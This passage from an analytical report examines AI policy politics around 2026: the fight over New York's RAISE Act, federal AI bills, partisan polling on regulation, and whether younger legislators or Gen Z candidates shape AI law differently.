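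It is harder to say whether the fight made AI matter more to voters. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen more in importance than any other issue but ranked only 29th out of 39. One Manhattan primary can't have caused a national change. Pollsters could have measured the fight's local effect by asking voters in the 12th district and a neighbouring one to rank AI before and after the advertisements.

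Bores had warned that the attacks would frighten other legislators. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, agrees that both networks were partly sending a signal to politicians. Since a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act beat its author, a cautious legislator might conclude that it is safe to vote for such a law but risky to write one. The same day's results in Utah suggest that a legislator can write one and still win. Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked the super PACs' money and won a seat in the state senate.

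### What became law

Of the measures these politicians are known for, only one had become law by early December 2026:

| Measure | Main sponsor | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, New York | Alex Bores | Law, in a weakened form |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley | Introduced September 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act | Bernie Sanders | Introduced March 2026 |
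| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | Introduced September 2026 |
| Manchester Compact | Andy Burnham | Proposed for talks in 2027 |

Hawley's bill deserves more notice than it got. According to the magazine Reason (2025), it would require developers of advanced AI to give the energy secretary code, training data and other details on request, and would fine them $1 million a day if they released a system without complying. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists one Democratic and one Republican cosponsor. The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee too, where a conservative sponsor and bipartisan support helped no more than Sanders's fame had.

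The state law came from a little-known legislator who accepted changes to get it passed. State legislatures pass more laws than Congress, so this is weak evidence that quiet work is more effective than publicity. But it shows that the politicians who draw the most attention to AI are not necessarily the ones who regulate it.

### Whether politicians turn AI into a party issue

If Sanders becomes the best-known advocate of AI safety, Republicans may reject it because of him. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of state lawmaking by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, suggests how that could happen. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, but 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans favoured formal government regulation.

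Jacobson and colleagues also traced the history of four state laws. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican sponsor dropped a requirement that courts' risk-assessment software be free of bias but kept the transparency requirement, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. In Colorado in 2021, civil rights and consumer groups opposed insurers over racial discrimination in pricing, no academic testified, and the vote split along party lines. A year later, six academics supported a Colorado bill to restrict facial recognition, and some Republicans voted for it.

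Neutral experts may have made the difference in Colorado, but the two bills also concerned different industries, and the second faced far fewer opponents. Only about 2% of the legislators invited to the survey took part. Still, the findings suggest that Sanders's bill would divide the parties even with another sponsor, because it creates a large federal agency and threatens companies with closure.

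Opinions of AI companies have begun to divide by party. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in the Axios Harris poll, OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap for Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Trump administration, was only one point. But 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved in the past year, so the newspaper goes too far in claiming that Democrats have almost no favourable view of such companies. The scores measure how people feel about the companies, not whether they want the government to inspect the companies' models.

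The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about regulation directly. It surveyed about 1,300 Americans in February and March 2026 and interviewed most of them again that summer. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives both sets of results:

| Opinion | When | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Feb–Mar | 77% | 53% | 24 |
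| | June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | Feb–Mar | 57% | 39% | 18 |
| | June–July | 69% | 54% | 15 |

Majorities in both parties wanted more regulation, but the parties were far apart. The gap between them fell slightly from spring to summer, but that means little because each measurement of the gap has a margin of error of about seven points.

Naming politicians produced a much bigger divide. In the spring survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, a gap of 65 points. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) stresses that this was the smallest gap among the eight issues tested. It was also nearly three times the gap on whether the government had done too little. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but the wider gap is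 what Zaller would predict when people can answer by party loyalty.

The data centre results provide a partial test of Sanders's own effect. He introduced his moratorium bill five days after the spring survey ended. By the summer, opposition to data centres had risen by 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats. If his sponsorship had put Republicans off, their opposition should have stalled. But many of them may never have heard of his bill, and local disputes may have mattered far more to them than anything he did. Repeating the survey after the new Congress votes on AI bills would be a harder test, because voters will then be able to see where each party stands.

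## Younger representatives

Many people want younger representatives to deal with AI, arguing that younger politicians will live longest with the results, know the technology better, or can reach voters who ignore older politicians. Politicians of widely different ages have taken up the issue. Alex Bores was in his mid-thirties when he wrote New York's AI safety law, and Bernie Sanders was 84 when he announced his bill to ban superintelligence.

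Haydon and Curry note in *Congress is old. Does it matter?* that about a third of Americans over 25 are under 40, compared with fewer than 5% of members of Congress in recent years. Roll Call's *Congress' wide age gap comes into focus* (2026) cites a CNN poll from July in which nearly six in ten adults called it a major problem that a quarter of Congress was over 70. Voters still tend to re-elect older incumbents, so they may object to the age of Congress as a whole but not to the age of their own representative.

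### Living longest with the results

Braxton Mitchell, a 26-year-old Republican in Montana's legislature, says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘No one’s coming to save us but us’* (2026) that legislators' decisions will "impact my generation the most". His argument applies to AI, though he wasn't talking specifically about it. A 25-year-old can expect to live with today's choices for more than 50 years, and an 80-year-old for less than ten.

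Having a longer future doesn't determine which AI policy someone should prefer. Young people have the most years to lose if AI causes a catastrophe, but also the most to gain if it cures diseases they would otherwise get in old age. Children have the longest futures, but they can't vote or stand for office, and a childless 29-year-old doesn't necessarily represent them better than a grandmother does.

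The argument also depends on how soon AI's effects arrive. If AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, as some of Jacob Coxon's former colleagues feared, most 80-year-old senators would probably live long enough to face that danger too. The age gap matters more for slower changes, such as the loss of the junior jobs in which people learn a profession. Even then, fairness is a reason to have more young members in Congress as a whole, but it doesn't show that a particular young candidate would do more for young people than an older opponent.

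### Using AI and governing it

Amanda Litman leads Run for Something, which works to elect progressive candidates. In Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns*, she says that "people who actually understand technology" can govern it better. The Up and Up, a newsletter about Generation Z (people born between 1997 and 2012), makes a similar case in *It’s the first AI election. But it won’t be the last*. The article calls AI literacy the bare minimum for future members of Congress and blames much of the harm from social media on politicians who didn't understand or use the platforms.

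Using an AI product teaches people some things a legislator needs to know. Someone who has watched a chatbot invent a court case will know to ask a company how often that happens. But daily use doesn't teach anyone how to write a safety test that a company can't cheat on, or which agency could enforce it. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and spent eight years in industry, and his knowledge of AI comes far more from that than from his age. Don Beyer, the Virginia congressman who signed the superintelligence statement, started a master's degree in machine learning in his seventies.

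### Markey and Moulton

The Democratic primary for the Senate in Massachusetts turned this disagreement into a campaign issue. Senator Ed Markey, 80, faced Representative Seth Moulton, 47, who wanted age limits for members of Congress. *This baby boomer vs. Gen X Senate race emerges as key test* (Willingham, 2026) describes a debate in which Markey was asked whether he used AI tools such as Claude or ChatGPT in his work. He replied that he used "whatever comes up" on his iPhone or iPad and didn't know which companies that involved.

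Moulton said the answer was potentially disqualifying and showed why the country needed new leaders to regulate these technologies. Markey replied that it made no difference whether the product was called Siri or Claude, and that safeguards mattered more. He pointed to his bills on AI's effects on children, workers, civil rights and the environment. One of them, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, would require independent checks for bias in software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Another, also from 2024, would have the Environmental Protection Agency study AI's environmental effects.

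These bills are better evidence of how Markey would govern AI than his answer about his iPad. They are limited as achievements, since introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. His staff may have understood the details better than he did, which is normal for a senator but makes it harder for him to question a company's witness without their help.

Young people disagreed about how much the answer mattered. Arsen Bagdassarian, an 18-year-old Moulton supporter, was surprised at how "clueless" Markey seemed and wanted leaders who understood what they were regulating. Matt Kelly, who leads the College Democrats at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, admitted the answer was poor but still backed Markey. A company had proposed a data centre in Lowell, and Kelly cared more about Markey's support for regulating such projects. The national High School Democrats and College Democrats also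 endorsed Markey. Endorsements and a few interviews don't show how most young people voted, but they show that politically active young Democrats were willing to support an 80-year-old over a much younger man.

Markey won on 1 September with 64.9% of the vote to Moulton's 35.1%, with about 96% of ballots counted, according to Lee (2026), in *80-Year-Old Sen. Ed Markey Holds Off Younger Challenger in Democratic Primary*. He led by almost 30 points, so he could have lost several points over the AI answer and still won easily. The candidates also differed on much else. Markey ran as the only progressive in the race, and Moulton had angered some Democrats with remarks about transgender athletes. Smith and Wolman (2026), in *Markey rolls to victory*, attribute the result partly to Markey's progressive reputation. A poll of primary voters by age, with a question about the debate, would have been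 better evidence of AI's effect on the vote than the result was.

### Reaching younger voters

Markey had already beaten a younger opponent in 2020, when he was 74 and Joseph Kennedy III was 34 years his junior. According to Roll Call, part of his strategy was to energise young voters with his progressive record. Young voters may therefore support an older politician whose policies they like.

James Talarico's Senate win in Texas is the best case for a young messenger. Moore (2026), in *How Gen Z voters helped fuel a blue wave for Democrats*, reports that Talarico, a 37-year-old Democrat, won by 12 points overall and by 60 among Generation Z. But Americans under 30 voted decisively for Democrats nationwide that November, which means many of his young voters would have supported an older Democrat too. A fairer test would compare the 48-point gap between his two margins with the same gap for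 older Democratic candidates in similar states.

An online following isn't enough to win either. Deja Foxx, a 25-year-old content creator, lost a 2025 Democratic primary in Arizona by a wide margin (Michigan Public, *A playbook is forming for younger candidates*, 2025). The winner, Adelita Grijalva, was 54 and the daughter of the congressman who had long held the seat. Her family name would have made the race hard for any newcomer. A campaign that only wants to reach young people can work with creators who already have a young audience, without getting anyone elected.

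### Whether age changes what lawmakers work on

Political scientists have studied whether older members of Congress give more attention to older people's concerns. Curry and Haydon (2015), in *Lawmaker Age, Issue Salience, and Descriptive Representation in Congress*, examined the 13,600 bills that voting members of the House introduced from 2005 to 2008. They identified 463 that dealt mainly with older people, on subjects such as housing for the elderly and Medicare, the public health insurance programme for over-65s.

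They then split all the bills by how much coverage *The New York Times* gave the general subject. Their statistical model adjusted for whether the sponsor was in the majority party, the sponsor's ideology and three committee memberships. To separate the sponsor's age from pressure by voters, it also adjusted for the share of the district over 65, Social Security spending there, and the number of people on Medicare in the state. Their results imply these changes in the odds that a bill was about older people:

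| Bills | Number | Per extra year of the sponsor's age | Per extra percentage point of the district over 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13,600 | +0.1% | +4.2% |
| Widely covered subjects | 7,025 | −1.0% | +5.3% (significant) |
| Less covered subjects | 6,575 | +2.9% (significant) | −2.6% |

Voters' ages had a detectable effect only on subjects that got news attention, and the lawmaker's age only on less covered ones. Curry and Haydon's explanation is that organised older voters press every lawmaker on a well-known programme such as Medicare, while problems such as elder abuse depend more on members who feel a personal connection to them. The published version, *Lawmaker Age, Issue Salience, and Senior Representation in Congress* (Curry and Haydon, 2018), reached the same conclusion.

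The age effect is uncertain and, in absolute terms, small. According to the 2015 draft, a 62-year-old was 67% more likely than a 48-year-old to introduce a bill about older people on a less covered subject. The model's estimate of 2.9% a year implies a smaller increase, about 50% in the odds over 14 years (e^(0.029 × 14) ≈ 1.5), with a margin of error from about 2% to 120%.

Only 131 of the 6,575 bills on less covered subjects, or 2%, were about older people, so a 50% rise could mean going from about 1.6% of a member's bills on these subjects to 2.4%. The average House seat produced about 15 such bills in those four years, so replacing eight 48-year-old members with eight 62-year-olds would have added roughly one bill about older people.

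Older members have also usually served longer, which might give them time for neglected subjects whatever their age, and the draft's model didn't adjust for length of service. The study covered attention to older people, not to young people or technology, so applying it to AI involves some guesswork. The evidence on younger members is weaker. Roll Call, for example, observed that they tend to concentrate on matters like child care because many are raising families.

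If the same pattern holds for AI, a representative's age would have mattered most around 2017, when hardly anyone in Congress mentioned the subject. By 2026 AI was constantly in the news, and lawmakers of every age had reason to respond to voters. Age could still matter for less noticed parts of AI policy, such as software that screens applicants for their first job. But judging by Curry and Haydon's figures, a few more young members would probably add only a handful of bills even there.

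Researchers could test this with existing data. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rates every sitting member of Congress on AI policy from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), based on votes and public statements. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Comparing the scores of older and younger members of the same party, from similar districts, would show whether age predicts members' positions on the issues where party does not.

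### Generation Z candidates

Few Generation Z candidates get far enough for voters to judge them on AI. Future Caucus, a nonpartisan group that works with young officials, counted 3,918 people who filed to run for Congress and found or estimated the ages of 2,758 (*On the Rise 2026*, 2026). Only 4% of those, or about 110, belonged to Generation Z. By early September, 21.2% of the Generation Z candidates, or about 23 people, were still in the race, compared with 44.5% of baby boomers (Contreras, *Gen Z and millennials are running for Congress in record numbers*, 2026).

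Most of the others failed to win for reasons other than voters' objections to their age. Nearly a third of Generation Z candidates never qualified for a primary ballot, and one in six ran outside the two main parties. Older generations also include most of the incumbents, who are hard to beat. Political experience seems to help. Nearly 40% of challengers who had served in a state legislature reached the general election, compared with 26.2% of those who hadn't, and only 1.7% of Generation Z candidates had served in one.

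Melat Kiros, a 29-year-old democratic socialist, was the best-known winner. CBS News' *Melat Kiros makes history as first woman from Gen Z elected* (2026) reports that she beat Diana DeGette, who had represented Denver for 15 terms, and in November became the first Generation Z woman to win a seat in Congress. The Philadelphia Inquirer lists AI among the frustrations that drove candidates like her, along with the pandemic, social media and the war in Gaza. Her victory is weak evidence that voters wanted a young person to deal with AI, because she ran against the party establishment on many other issues.

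Cameron Kasky made AI more central to his campaign. Briefly's *A battle against the AI oligarchy is brewing* describes him running against "AI oligarchs" in the Manhattan district where Bores also ran. Micah Lasher won the nomination, but he and Bores also favoured regulation, so voters who wanted it did not have to choose the youngest candidate. In Arizona, Brendan Trachsel, a 25-year-old Green, ran for the state legislature on a platform that included moratoriums on data centres. No third-party candidate had ever won a seat there, so a defeat would be weak evidence that voters opposed the moratoriums.

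Some slightly older challengers had more conventional AI platforms. Luke Bronin, 47, who wanted to use taxes to spread the wealth that AI creates, unseated the 78-year-old Connecticut congressman John Larson. Mallory McMorrow, who proposed to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, lost Michigan's Senate primary to Abdul El-Sayed. These contests involved too many other issues to show whether an AI platform helps a younger candidate.

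### Encode and influence from outside office

Young people have probably had more influence on AI law through Encode than through seats in Congress. Sneha Revanur founded the group in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments, often made by algorithms. Voters rejected the measure that November. Encode deserves only a little of the credit, because the bail industry had spent millions of dollars opposing the measure.

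Encode later co-sponsored SB 1047, which in California means it formally backed the bill and worked with its author. After Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, Encode co-sponsored a milder one, SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. The law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Encode shares the credit for it with the bill's other supporters and with a group of experts Newsom had asked for advice after the veto. The experts' report probably made SB 53 easier for him to accept.

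State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, was in his fifties. Young campaigners supplied some of the pressure and expertise, and an experienced legislator got the bills passed. This is quicker than waiting for young candidates to gain seniority. In Congress, as Curry explained to Roll Call, members who stay longer are more likely to become committee chairs, so a newcomer like Kiros will have little control over which AI bills get a hearing.

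### How far young people's views differ

Age makes a much bigger difference to how much people use AI than to how much they worry about it. In a Pew survey from early 2025, 58% of adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 and over. In another Pew survey that year, about six in ten adults under 30 thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with about four in ten of the oldest group. Young people's greater familiarity with AI had not made them less worried about this effect. Both surveys predate the accidents and warnings of 2026, which may have changed opinion more in one age group than another.

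Young people can't be much keener on government safety rules than older adults, because overall support is already so high. In the Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 86% of all adults favoured independent safety standards even if they slowed companies down. Adults under 30 make up about a fifth of the adult population. If all of them agreed, support among older adults would be (86 − 20) ÷ 0.8 = 82.5%, so young people could be at most 17.5 points ahead. They could be behind by more than that. If only 66% of them agreed, support among older adults would be 91%, which is 25 points higher.

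Younger and older representatives may differ more in their priorities than in their votes. When the Seismic Foundation tested messages about AI, extinction came last of six subjects overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. In The Up and Up's discussions with young people, the loss of entry-level jobs came up often. A younger representative might therefore spend more time on entry-level jobs, or be more willing to talk about extinction, while voting for the same safety standards as an older colleague.

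These differences are too small to justify choosing a representative by age. Views on AI vary more within each age group than between the typical young person and the typical old one, as they did among Markey's and Moulton's teenage supporters. Voters who care about AI would learn more from a candidate's bills, advisers and committee assignments than from the candidate's age.
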